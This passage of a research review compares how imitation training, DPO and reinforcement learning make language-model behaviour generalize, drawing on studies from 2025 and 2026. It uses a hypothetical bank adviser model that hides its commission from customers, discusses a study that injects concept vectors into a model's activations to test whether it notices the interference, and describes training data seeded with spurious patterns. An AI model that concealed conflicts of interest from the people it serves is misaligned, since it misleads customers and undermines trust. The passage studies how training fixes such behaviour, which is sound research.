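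With β = 0.01, these changes would lower the DPO loss only to 0.49, so training would change the model further. Reducing β did help most in the experiment. The model then sometimes talked like a pirate, but it also answered some ordinary requests with long strings of meaningless symbols.

Another researcher reproduced the failure, then told the model in every training and test prompt to play a fictional character. With this instruction, a larger Qwen model used pirate speech in about 60% of its answers to new prompts. This fits the explanation, because the instruction makes unusual speech more likely before training. These informal reports cover only a few models, but they suggest that pairwise training works best on behaviour the model already shows some of the time. The adviser in the example, which discloses its commission in 20% of its answers, would be a better candidate for pairwise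 training.

The first group also found that imitating another model's answers often made their models worse at mathematics, apparently because the models picked up an unfamiliar style of reasoning. DPO on pairs of answers from another model did not have this effect. If both answers in a pair come from the same model, much of the style they share should cancel out.

### Which parts of the human account carry over

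In DPO, a pair of answers isolates a feature much as contrasting cases do for people, but the mechanism is otherwise quite unlike the one education researchers describe. The students who invented a crowdedness index looked back and forth between the companies. DPO software calculates the probability of each answer without the other in the model's input, then compares the results only by subtraction.

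People also benefit from hearing the principle, as Schwartz and Bransford's students did from the lecture. If a trainee at the bank compares a long letter that discloses the commission with a short one that doesn't, an instructor can explain in one sentence that length is irrelevant. A preference pair contains only the two answers and a label for the better one, so DPO reinforces every difference between them, including length. Other pairs can correct this, for example if the rejected answer is longer in half of them and shorter in the other half.

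Because DPO relies on many pairs, it tolerates wrong labels better than Mitchell's method does. A mislabelled pair shifts the weights only slightly, and correctly labelled pairs can shift them back.

The order of examples can also matter in DPO, because the size of each step depends on the margin the model has already reached. Xu and colleagues paired answers from stronger and weaker models, and improved their results further by training on easier pairs before harder ones.

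## Reinforcement learning against imitation: what explains the gap, 2025 to 2026

Much of the recent debate about whether imitation generalizes is based on comparisons with reinforcement learning (RL) rather than DPO. In most of these experiments, the reward comes from a program that checks the model's answers, not from a reward model. If RL transfers better than imitation, the reason may be that RL also trains on the model's failed attempts, which serve as negative examples.

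### The claim that imitation memorizes

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In one, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the other, the model followed a route through city streets. It learned to give its moves as compass directions, such as "northeast", and then had to use relative ones, such as "slightly left".

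Both methods started from the same model, which had already gone through some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. The table shows accuracy under the new rules, measured per problem in the card game and per step in navigation.

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
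| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Most of the gap arises because SFT made the model worse. In the text version of navigation, the model could already use relative directions well, and SFT almost eliminated this ability. RL's gains under the new rules were modest, especially in the card game.

RL gained more when the rules stayed the same and only the images changed. After training on routes in New York, the model's success rate in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

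The model could try each problem several times, with the checker's response to earlier attempts added to its prompt. On the new card rule, RL improved accuracy by about 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one. RL also failed completely without the initial SFT, because the original model's answers were too rambling to earn any reward.

### From the same problem to an unrelated one

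*The Generalization Spectrum* shows in more detail how transfer declines. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 programming problems. SFT trained the model to imitate reference solutions in Python, including the reasoning behind them, while RL rewarded programs that passed every test. The table compares the two methods at the point where each model solved about 70% of the training problems.

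| Test problem | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem, in Python | 26% | 69% | 71% |
| Original problem, in C++ | 24% | 44% | 63% |
| Same task with a new story | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Different problem of the same family | 24% | 18% | 32% |
| Unrelated problem | 22% | 20% | 34% |

With SFT, the benefit disappeared as soon as the story changed. With RL, it shrank but remained positive throughout.

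The researchers also had another model classify the failed attempts. On the original problems, SFT reduced failures caused by an unsuitable algorithm from 116 to 62, and RL reduced them to 44. On the retold problems, SFT reduced them only from 177 to 172, while RL reduced them to 125. SFT taught the model which algorithm to use, but the model mostly needed the original wording to recognize the problem.

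RL's advantage is less certain on the more distant problems than on the near ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained on 256 problems instead of 64, RL still did better in C++ and somewhat better on the retold problems, but the methods performed about equally on the last two levels.

### Where reinforcement learning stops transferring

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available RL models with the models their developers started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields the RL training covered and fell by 3.2 points in other fields. The results varied widely. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger version gained about 25 points in both.

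These models differed in their data and training methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a small model with RL, each on 40,000 problems from a single field: mathematics, programming, or subjects that require more factual knowledge. Overall, none of the three improved significantly outside its own field, and the mathematics and programming models got significantly worse there. Training on mathematics helped with programming, but not with questions about subjects such as law, medicine and finance. With a different starting model, mathematics training produced a small gain of 1.4 points in the other fields.

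The study did not include imitation, so it can't show which method transfers better. But it shows that training a model against its own failures is not enough to carry a skill over to very different tasks.

### Instructions that never changed

Models trained by imitation may have failed Chu and colleagues' tests because the rules never varied during training. If every training prompt includes the rule that face cards count as 10, the model can get every answer right without using that part of the prompt.

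Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to imitate correct moves, written as "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the test, they told the models to use other symbols, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. A Qwen model's success rate dropped from 98% to zero.

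The researchers then built a version of the test that gave the new instructions but still accepted only the old words. The model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions.

They then replaced the four direction words with random words that changed with each training example. After this change, imitation succeeded with the new symbols 84% to 92% of the time, compared with 55% to 76% for RL. Every training answer was still correct. Like the students who compared buses packed at different densities, the model needed examples in which the important feature varied, but it did not need examples of mistakes.

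However, models trained on varied instructions still failed the test that Chu and colleagues had used if they learned only from bare answers. When face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, these models succeeded only 6% to 7% of the time, compared with 76% to 80% for RL. Imitation reached 89% when the training answers also contained step-by-step reasoning. Lin and colleagues took this reasoning from a model they had already trained on the same task with RL, so the result doesn't show that imitation could have done as well without RL.

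### More answers, from a closer source

RL also usually learns from many more answers than SFT does. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 sets of other reasoning questions. RL used eight attempts at each problem. The SFT runs varied in the number of answers and in which model wrote them. RL raised the original model's average score on the 12 tests from 33.8 to 43.8.

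| Source of the answers for SFT | One correct answer per problem | As many answers as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a larger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but that difference is within one standard error, so the two are effectively tied. Repeating a smaller set of answers until the amount of computation matched worked less well, so the variety of the answers seems to matter, not just the length of the training.

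SFT caught up with RL using answers that came mostly from the RL-trained model, but remained 7 points behind when all the answers came from Qwen3-14B. This shows that imitation can pass on a skill that generalizes, though RL may have been necessary to produce that skill.

Some of the gap may have little to do with reasoning. After imitating one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model probably failed to give its answers in a form the scoring software recognized. This test and a variant of it account for 6.3 points of the 8.9-point gap between that model and the one trained with RL.

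### The model's own answers

RL trains a model on answers it has just written. This on-policy data may damage the model less, because the model doesn't have to adopt another writer's style. Lin and colleagues describe two studies from 2025 that support this explanation. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that SFT made models forget more of their earlier abilities than RL did, and moved their behaviour further from the original model's. Huan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved performance in other fields, while SFT often made it worse on tasks that don't require reasoning.

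The effect of on-policy data is hard to separate from the effect of negative examples. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the RL method in most of these experiments, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Each answer i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

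In the log-linear model from the previous section, let p be the share of correct answers, and let φ⁺ and φ⁻ be the average features of the correct and the wrong answers. Leaving aside GRPO's limits on the size of a step, the first step moves the weights along

√(p(1 − p)) · (φ⁺ − φ⁻)

This is a contrast between good and bad answers, as in DPO. Now suppose that developers throw away the wrong answers and have the model imitate its own correct ones. The imitation step is φ⁺ − φ̄, where φ̄ is the average over all the model's answers. Since φ̄ = pφ⁺ + (1 − p)φ⁻, this equals

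(1 − p) · (φ⁺ − φ⁻)

On a single problem, training a model to imitate its own correct answers initially changes it in the same direction as also training it against its wrong answers.

Imitating a long letter written by someone else taught the bank's adviser to write longer letters as well as to disclose its commission. Suppose instead that the bank selects the 20% of the adviser's own answers that disclose the commission, and that these match the rest in length and politeness. Imitating them increases disclosure without changing length or politeness. A near miss has the same effect in DPO.

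The methods still differ in how much the model learns from each problem. When the share of correct answers rises from two in eight to seven in eight, the factor in front of the bracket falls from 0.43 to 0.33 for GRPO and from 0.75 to 0.13 for imitation. Negative examples therefore matter more once the model fails only occasionally.

GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all the sampled answers are correct or all are wrong, and it gives the most weight to problems where half are correct. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage to this emphasis on problems of medium difficulty, and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap.

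Zhang and colleagues tested on-policy imitation directly by having the original model attempt the 64 programming problems, keeping the programs that passed every test, and training the model to imitate them. The next table compares the methods at the point where each solved about 60% of the training problems. The answers from GPT-OSS-20B, a different model, were the least similar to what Qwen would have written.

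| Test problem | Imitating GPT-OSS-20B | Imitating reference solutions | Imitating its own correct answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem, in C++ | 28% | 41% | 40% | 54% |
| Same task with a new story | 23% | 31% | 34% | 38% |
| Different problem of the same family | 17% | 19% | 29% | 33% |
| Unrelated problem | 14% | 22% | 31% | 35% |

On the last two levels, training the model to imitate its own correct answers closed about 70% of the gap between ordinary SFT and RL. When each method had learned about 70% of the training problems, the remaining gap on these levels was one point. Most of RL's advantage on distant problems in this experiment therefore did not require training against wrong answers.

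Changing the programming language gave the opposite result. On-policy imitation did no better than ordinary SFT, and RL kept a 14-point lead. With only 64 problems at each level, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but a 14-point difference is harder to explain that way.

On-policy data did not always help. In self-distillation, another on-policy method, the model writes its own answers and learns to make them more like what it would write with the reference solution in its prompt. This worked well in C++ (51% accuracy) and on the retold problems (40%), but on the two most distant levels accuracy fell to 13% and 16%, well below the model's accuracy before training.

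### Imitating wrong answers

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems by whether the final answer was correct. They then trained other models to imitate either the correct solutions or the wrong ones.

| Model trained | Mathematics, after correct solutions | Mathematics, after wrong solutions | General reasoning, after correct solutions | General reasoning, after wrong solutions |
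|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

With a smaller Qwen model included, the models that imitated wrong solutions scored an average of 12 points higher on general reasoning. When the researchers instead trained the models on general knowledge questions and tested them on mathematics, the average advantage of wrong solutions was only 2 points, and two of the five models did no better with wrong solutions.

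Tian and colleagues call the wrong solutions "negatives", but they trained the model to imitate them just like good answers, without marking them as wrong. Because the training didn't contrast good answers with bad ones, the result can't show that contrast improves transfer.

Their explanation is that a solution with a wrong final answer often contains many sound steps. They also argue that wrong solutions are more varied, which makes it harder for the model to rely on a few standard patterns. The model learned more slowly from wrong solutions, and its word choice became less predictable. Problem difficulty may also have contributed, since a model fails more often on hard problems.

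It is unclear how much bad reasoning the models copied. Another model sorted the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions by type of error. It found 195 logical errors and 27 calculation errors, but placed 2,599 solutions in a category called "evaluation system".

The experiments in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* support the main finding. Imitating 40,000 correct solutions together with about 99,000 wrong ones, added to match the number of answers in RL, further improved performance outside mathematics.

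Wrong solutions seem to help because they share useful content with correct ones, such as intermediate steps. DPO would cancel much of this shared content and train the model on the differences. The benefit is unlikely to extend to dispositions like honesty, because a model that imitates well-argued but dishonest letters learns the dishonesty along with the arguments.

### What is left for the rejected answers

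To isolate the effect of failed attempts, an experimenter could run RL twice and set all negative advantages to zero in one of the runs. Both models would learn from their own new answers, but only one would also train against its failures. None of the experiments above ran this comparison.

The comparison between RL and on-policy imitation comes closest to isolating the effect of negative examples, but under RL the model kept generating new answers as it improved, while imitation used a fixed set of answers from the original model. RL's lead in C++ could therefore come from the negative examples, the fresh answers, or both. The stage of training may also matter, as it did when Wang and colleagues measured the effect of rejected answers in DPO.

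Even a clear answer for RL might not apply to pairwise training such as DPO. RL uses whatever mistakes the model makes, and these can differ from its correct answers in many ways. With DPO, developers can choose rejected answers that differ from the preferred ones in one important respect.

These experiments also measure skills, whereas a disposition concerns what a model does with the skills it has. A model that fails a programming problem usually can't solve it, but an adviser that hides its commission may already be able to disclose it and has to learn when to do so.

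Still, a weak imitation baseline can easily make negative examples look valuable. A baseline with a single fixed prompt, few answers, or answers from an unfamiliar model may transfer badly for reasons unrelated to the lack of negatives. Pairwise training allows a cleaner test because researchers can remove the rejected answers and keep the prompts and good answers the same.

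## The same answers with and without the rejected ones, 2025 to 2026

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports the most thorough comparison of this kind, an experiment on whether a model notices interference with its internal activity. The researchers trained copies of a model in nine ways on the same 5,000 preference pairs.

### Noticing interference

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers recorded one layer's numbers while the model read a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. The result, v, roughly represents the idea of bread. To interfere with the model, they added v to the layer's normal activity h:

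h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength. They told the model that they would inject a thought in half of the trials, and asked each time whether it detected one. Another model judged whether the answer claimed to detect something. The score is the rate of such claims in trials with interference, minus the rate in trials without it.

Most runs started from OLMo-3.1-32B after its developers had trained it by imitation. The pairs came from the developers' preference data, which covers ordinary requests about subjects such as code, science and safety, so the test is an extreme case of far transfer.

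| Further training | Score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 ± 2.4 |
| DPO | +14.4 ± 1.6 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 ± 2.1 |
| Margin loss with a KL penalty | +14.3 ± 1.6 |
| DPO with shuffled labels | +0.6 ± 2.8 |
| DPO with reversed labels | −21.8 ± 3.2 |
| Imitation of the preferred answers | −13.5 ± 3.6 |
| Imitation of the preferred answers with a KL penalty | −15.6 ± 3.6 |
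| Imitation of the rejected answers | −16.2 ± 3.6 |

For the shuffled run, the researchers gave each pair a 50% chance of having its two answers swapped. For the reversed run, they swapped the answers in every pair. The margin loss is a pairwise method with a different formula from DPO:

max(0, 1 − [ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻]) + 0.5 · KL

Here ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, each divided by the answer's length. The first term reaches zero once ℓ⁺ exceeds ℓ⁻ by 1, when the preferred answer's tokens are on average about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected answer's.

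Imitation left the score roughly where it was, whether the model was trained to copy the preferred answers or the rejected ones. The model in the shuffled run was trained on both kinds of answer and still could not distinguish cases with interference from cases without it. The ability appeared only when training consistently favoured the better answer over the worse one. The margin loss worked just as well as DPO, so the ability did not depend on DPO's formula. DPO applied directly to the base model, without the earlier round of imitation, still produced a score of +8.4.

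### How much of the gap is contrast

A model that claimed to detect something at random should score about 0, so the negative scores need an explanation. Strong interference may have garbled some of the answers, which the judge was instructed to count as "no". A model that says "yes" to almost everything would then be scored as saying it less often under interference. The starting model did raise many false alarms, while the version its developers trained further with DPO raised almost none. Imitation may therefore have simply preserved a tendency to say "yes".

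In the shuffled run, DPO still raised the score by 12 points over the starting model, even though the labels were random. Correct labels added another 14, so about half of the total gain depends on knowing which answer is better. Part of the gain may come from anything that makes the model say "yes" less readily, since a model that always answers "no" would score 0 too.

The researchers traced the ability in another model, Google's Gemma3-27B, to components they call gates. The gates push the model towards answering "no", and interference suppresses them. The pattern was clear in the chat version and much weaker in the base version. This fits the idea that later training teaches the model to answer "no" by default unless something is unusual, but the comparison doesn't show which stage of Gemma's training produced the gates.

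The strength of the contrast also mattered. The score was +5.8 with β = 0.01 and −0.3 with β = 0.5, so at the higher setting the model learned nothing measurable about interference from the same pairs. The best DPO score for the Gemma base model was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's own chat version.

The subject of the pairs mattered less. Training on pairs from a single subject produced scores from +3.8 for safety to +14.9 for multilingual requests, and the score stayed at +8.3 or higher when any one subject was left out. What the model learned from the comparisons was therefore quite general, but it was also modest. Even after standard DPO, the model both noticed the interference and named the injected idea in only 7% of trials.

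Imitation can teach the ability directly. The researchers trained Gemma to write "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and name the idea when there was one, and to write "No" when there was not. They used 400 ideas and trained only a single list of numbers added to one layer. On 100 new ideas, detection rose by 75 points with no false alarms. Imitation therefore failed in the main experiment because training on unrelated data did not transfer to detection.

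In a further experiment with five models, each preferred answer affirmed that the model has internal states, or something that plays the same role, and each rejected answer denied it. DPO on about 1,000 of these pairs generally increased detection while false alarms stayed near zero, even though every pair favoured the more affirmative answer. Imitation on the same data did not reproduce this and often led models to claim detection indiscriminately.

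No control run had the model imitate its own best answers. The preferred answers in the main experiment probably came from other models, as they did in the pairs built for Olmo 3, and the reinforcement learning experiments showed that imitating unfamiliar answers is a weak baseline. The missing run would show whether imitation fails here in general or only when the answers come from other models.

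### A new answer format

Chen and colleagues also trained on the same preferred answers with and without rejected ones, but with a smaller change between training and test. Their model, which handles both images and text, learned to lay out its reasoning in one format and then had to use another. It learned the trained format fastest with imitation, but did poorly in the new one. With DPO it learned more slowly at first but did better in the new format, and DPO's lead on their generalization factor widened as training went on. Adding the imitation loss on the preferred answers to the DPO loss gave the best results.

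The two methods had equal amounts of data, but they had not learned the trained format equally well at each point. Some of imitation's disadvantage may come from training for longer than was useful. An experimenter could check this by comparing the methods at the same accuracy in the trained format.

Chen and colleagues' full training method uses pairs with a narrow contrast. Both answers reach the correct result, but the rejected one breaks the format, for example by leaving out the tags around the reasoning. If a rejected answer had the right format, the researchers deliberately broke it. DPO on such pairs teaches format and leaves the model's problem-solving mostly unchanged, whereas imitation also trains the model on the reasoning in every example. The finished model scored 4.1 points higher than the original on a broad test called MEGA-Bench, but it had also gone through reinforcement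 learning, so the gain can't be attributed to the rejected answers alone.

### Shortcuts planted in the data

A preferred answer can differ from the rejected one in ways unrelated to quality. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted such differences. In one data set, correct answers to questions about a document contained an irrelevant date, such as 1947, and incorrect answers did not. In another, correct answers to arithmetic problems lay between 1 and 5. The planted pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples.

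They trained Llama models of three sizes with imitation, DPO and KTO, a method that labels each answer as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing two. The tests covered a wider range of questions than the training data. Across 162 trained models, no method won everywhere:

- In most of the document tasks, imitation typically answered 40% to 48% of questions correctly, compared with 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO.
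- In arithmetic, DPO and KTO did better than imitation at both levels of contamination.
- In two of the three tasks that required following an instruction, nearly every model did badly.

The gradients from the simplified model explain the document result well. If only the correct answer contains a date, the date distinguishes it from the rejected answer just as correctness does, and DPO reinforces both. Imitation also trains the model to add dates, but it trains the model on everything else in the correct answer too, including what the answer takes from the document. Shuieh and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

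It is harder to explain why the same reasoning fails in arithmetic, where correct solutions also contained planted words. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that comparing right and wrong solutions helps the model understand individual steps better. Alternatively, the models may already have been able to do this arithmetic, and copying the short solutions in the data set may have disrupted their own method.

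Imitation scored higher on documents, but its scores also fell more sharply as contamination rose from 10% to 90%. When the arithmetic answers lay between 1 and 5, DPO and KTO scored higher but lost a little accuracy over the same range, while imitation sometimes gained. The overall scores may therefore reflect how well each method suits a task more than how well it resists a shortcut. Training on data without a planted pattern would help separate these two effects.

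### Where DPO collapsed

The clearest result against DPO comes from code completion. The models in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* fill a gap in a program, given the code before and after it. Small models often fill the gap with code that looks natural but refers to something that doesn't exist, such as an undefined function.

For each gap, the preferred answer was the developer's original code. For the rejected answer, the researchers asked OpenAI's models to write a plausible wrong version by changing one thing: the name of a function, an argument, a variable or an imported package. They then trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on about 100,000 examples, using imitation, DPO or ORPO, which adds a comparison with the rejected answer to the imitation loss. The table shows how often the completion matched the original exactly.

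| Test | Model size | Before | Imitation | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps that invite invented names | 3 billion | 45.9% | 58.7% | 13.3% | 59.7% |
| Gaps that invite invented names | 7 billion | 42.9% | 61.7% | 24.2% | 62.4% |
| Calls to software libraries | 7 billion | 53.9% | 72.6% | 38.1% | 71.0% |
| Several lines of Python | 3 billion | 27.1% | 11.0% | 19.5% | 9.3% |
| Several lines of Python | 7 billion | 16.1% | 22.9% | 3.4% | 23.7% |
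| A random stretch of Python | 3 billion | 41.7% | 41.7% | 47.2% | 40.2% |

Imitation and ORPO performed almost equally well on the errors the training targeted, so the rejected answers added almost nothing. The gains from imitation also carried over to programming languages absent from the training data. In C++, the larger model's accuracy rose from 27.2% to 67.2%.

The researchers attribute DPO's collapse to completions that run past the end of the gap. This may happen because the correct and wrong completions usually end at the same place, so the ending largely cancels out of the DPO gradient. A near miss focuses DPO on the name that differs, but the model also needed to learn when to stop, which imitation taught it.

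This can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers cut the larger model's completions to the correct number of lines, DPO's accuracy on invented names rose only from 24.2% to 25.8%. Extra text on the same line would still count as an error, but a model that had only failed to learn when to stop should have stayed near its original 42.9%. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, since it is most likely when a model represents the chosen and rejected answers as similar. ORPO, whose imitation term works against displacement, did not collapse on the same pairs. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using DPO alone on such pairs than against using rejected answers in general.

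In the smaller model, DPO beat imitation on all three Python tests, although the researchers write that it lost everywhere. Its lead was 8.5 points when the gap in the code covered several lines. Most training completions were short, and imitation made the smaller model write short ones everywhere. DPO did less damage here, which makes sense if both answers in each pair were short and their length cancelled out. Each test has only 118 to 164 problems.

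The researchers argue that imitation was enough because they had selected examples of the right difficulty, but they did not use their measure of difficulty to choose the 100,000 examples. In a separate experiment, they measured how many of three judging models accepted the wrong completion as correct, and trained the larger model by imitation on 5,000 examples at a time. It reached 32.7% with wrong completions that the judges rarely accepted and 37.7% with those they usually accepted, both below its accuracy before training. Imitation training doesn't use the wrong completions, so they could help only by identifying gaps worth practising on.

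### Reworded instructions

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied whether models follow an instruction consistently when its wording or details change. For example, one version of a request might ask for a blog post of at least 400 words, while another asks for around 450 words or adds a requirement about paragraphs. Their test has 541 groups of ten related requests, and a model passes a group only if it gets all ten right.

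They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 6,600 similar requests, using answers from the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that had passed an automatic check. Imitation steadily improved the model, which passed more than 45% of the groups after 200 training steps. DPO, which also used rejected answers from the same Llama model, did worse than imitation.

Two details of the setup put DPO at a disadvantage. If none of Llama's answers to a request had failed the check, the researchers used the longest one as the rejected answer. Both answers in such a pair are acceptable, so the pair trains the model only to be brief, which is unhelpful for requests that set a minimum length. Both methods also used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, but DPO often needs smaller steps. A later comparison of training methods for summaries used a rate ten times lower for DPO than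 for imitation.

Dong and colleagues also suspect the rejected answers, because an answer that breaks one of three rules still follows the other two, and penalizing it may discourage the parts that were right. They treat the experiment as exploratory and draw no conclusion about which method is best.

### Wrong answers that look right

If poor negatives explain some of DPO's failures, better ones should improve its results. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mathematics. Developers usually get rejected answers by sampling a model's solutions and keeping the wrong ones. Many of these are obviously bad, so a model can learn to avoid them without learning to reason more carefully.

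Di and colleagues trained a separate model to produce convincing wrong solutions, using reinforcement learning with an unusual reward:

- A wrong answer in the proper format earned 1 point, plus a bonus for how sound the reasoning looked.
- A correct answer in the proper format earned only a small bonus for the quality of its reasoning.
- An answer in a broken format lost 1 point.

The bonus for wrong answers came partly from a reward model that normally distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with 99% accuracy. In one example, it scored a convincing wrong solution at 3.34, slightly above the correct solution's 3.21, and an ordinary wrong solution at −3.13.

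The researchers then used DPO on three models already trained with reinforcement learning. The preferred answers were each model's own correct solutions. When the rejected answers were convincing wrong solutions, all three models improved their average score across seven tests, two of which covered subjects outside the mathematics training. The average gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 2.03%. No other source of negatives, including ordinary wrong solutions, improved all three models.

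This shows that the choice of negatives can decide whether DPO helps. But none of the runs trained a model on its own correct solutions alone, so the experiment can't show how much any negatives add to imitation. The convincing solutions also came from a Qwen model even when the model being trained was Llama, so those pairs still contain differences in style between the two models.

DPO failed in the code experiment, even though its negatives were also plausible. Its wrong completions were nearly identical to the right ones, while Di and colleagues' wrong solutions were separate pieces of reasoning that shared the right ones' format and apparent quality but not most of their text. Di and colleagues' preferred answers also came from the model being trained, unlike those in the code experiment. A good negative for DPO may need to be plausible without being nearly identical to the preferred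 answer, but no experiment here varied plausibility and textual similarity separately.

### From Reddit posts to news

The conclusion from the next comparison depends on what "generalize better" means. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models to summarize informal Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. A judging model compared each summary with a reference summary, and the score is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

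| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Reddit | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Imitation | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

The DPO model's win rate on news articles was 22 points higher than the imitation model's, so it would still be the better choice for someone who needs news summaries. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO transfers poorly, because its score fell by more than imitation's between Reddit and news. But that drop is large mainly because DPO did so well on Reddit. GRPO did about as well as DPO on news, and its drop was much smaller only because it had gained less on Reddit.

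The DPO model received further training after imitation, so its lead may partly reflect that extra training rather than the rejected answers. Another part of the study comes closer to isolating what rejected answers add. A much larger model wrote new summaries of the news articles, which became the preferred answers, and the original reference summaries became the rejected ones. The model trained on the new summaries by imitation alone won 83.4% of comparisons on news, while the model trained by imitation and then DPO won 78.5%. On Reddit posts, which were now the unfamiliar material, they won 95.7% and 95.8%.

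With a tenth of the data, DPO scored higher on Reddit, 96.3% to 92.8%, but still lower on news. These scores leave little room for improvement, and the rejected answers were often competent summaries written by people. These results provide no evidence that adding rejected answers reliably improves transfer once the preferred answers are strong.

The researchers also trained models on answers to engineering questions and tested them on cooking questions. The gap was small for every method, but the judging model may have underestimated it. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a DPO model explained how the vegetables stop fat from smoking and starting a fire. The judge tended to accept such engineering-style answers as helpful. A test of a disposition can fail in the same way if the judge rewards confident explanations without checking whether the behaviour suits the situation.

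### Tests that repeat the training objective

All of these experiments tested what the trained model wrote. The legal reward-model study instead compared the probabilities the model gave to a good and a bad answer, so DPO's large lead there doesn't show that the model's behaviour improved.

Suppose the bank's adviser writes one letter with a disclosure 2% of the time and a similar letter without it 3% of the time. Nearly all its other letters also leave out the commission. DPO then lowers the two probabilities to 1% and 0.1%. The adviser now passes the test, because it is ten times as likely to write the letter with the disclosure as the similar one without it. But it writes the letter with the disclosure half as often as before, and most customers still don't learn about the commission.

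The code models might have produced a similar contradiction. DPO trained them to assign a higher probability to the correct name than to the invented one, so a test of that preference could have shown a large improvement even in models whose completions had become much worse.

The table lists the comparisons by how far the behaviour had to generalize, farthest first. The last column gives the main difference, apart from the rejected answers, that could have affected the result.

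| Study | Distance of transfer | Winner | What was not held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Far: from ordinary requests to reports about interference | Pairwise training | Amount of text; DPO had several values of β |
| Di and colleagues | Mixed: mathematics and other subjects | Convincing negatives over ordinary ones | Source of the rejected answers; no run with preferred answers alone |
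| Karouzos and colleagues | Medium: from Reddit posts to news | DPO by score, imitation by size of the drop | DPO came after imitation, so training was longer |
| Chen and colleagues | Medium: a new answer format | DPO with an imitation term | How well each method had learned the trained format |
| Shuieh and colleagues | Near: similar tasks without the planted pattern | Imitation on documents, DPO and KTO in arithmetic | Training settings chosen separately for each method |
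| *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* | Near: the same kinds of error in new code | Imitation and ORPO, with DPO far behind | Amount of text |
| Dong and colleagues | Near: reworded instructions | Imitation | Suitability of the shared learning rate |
| Legal reward models | Near: new legal questions | DPO | The test measured what DPO trains |

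## Values and safety behaviour after imitation, preference and reinforcement training, 2025 to 2026

Most of the experiments so far tested skills, such as solving problems or completing code, and training may affect values differently. Two research groups tracked when models' values changed across successive stages of training, and they reached different conclusions about pairwise training.

### Where a model's stances come from

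Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured models' values by the stances they take. They had models answer each of 550 questions five times, covering 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. The researchers averaged these estimates for each topic, giving for example 30% support, 60% neutral and 10% opposition, and tracked how the averages changed during training.

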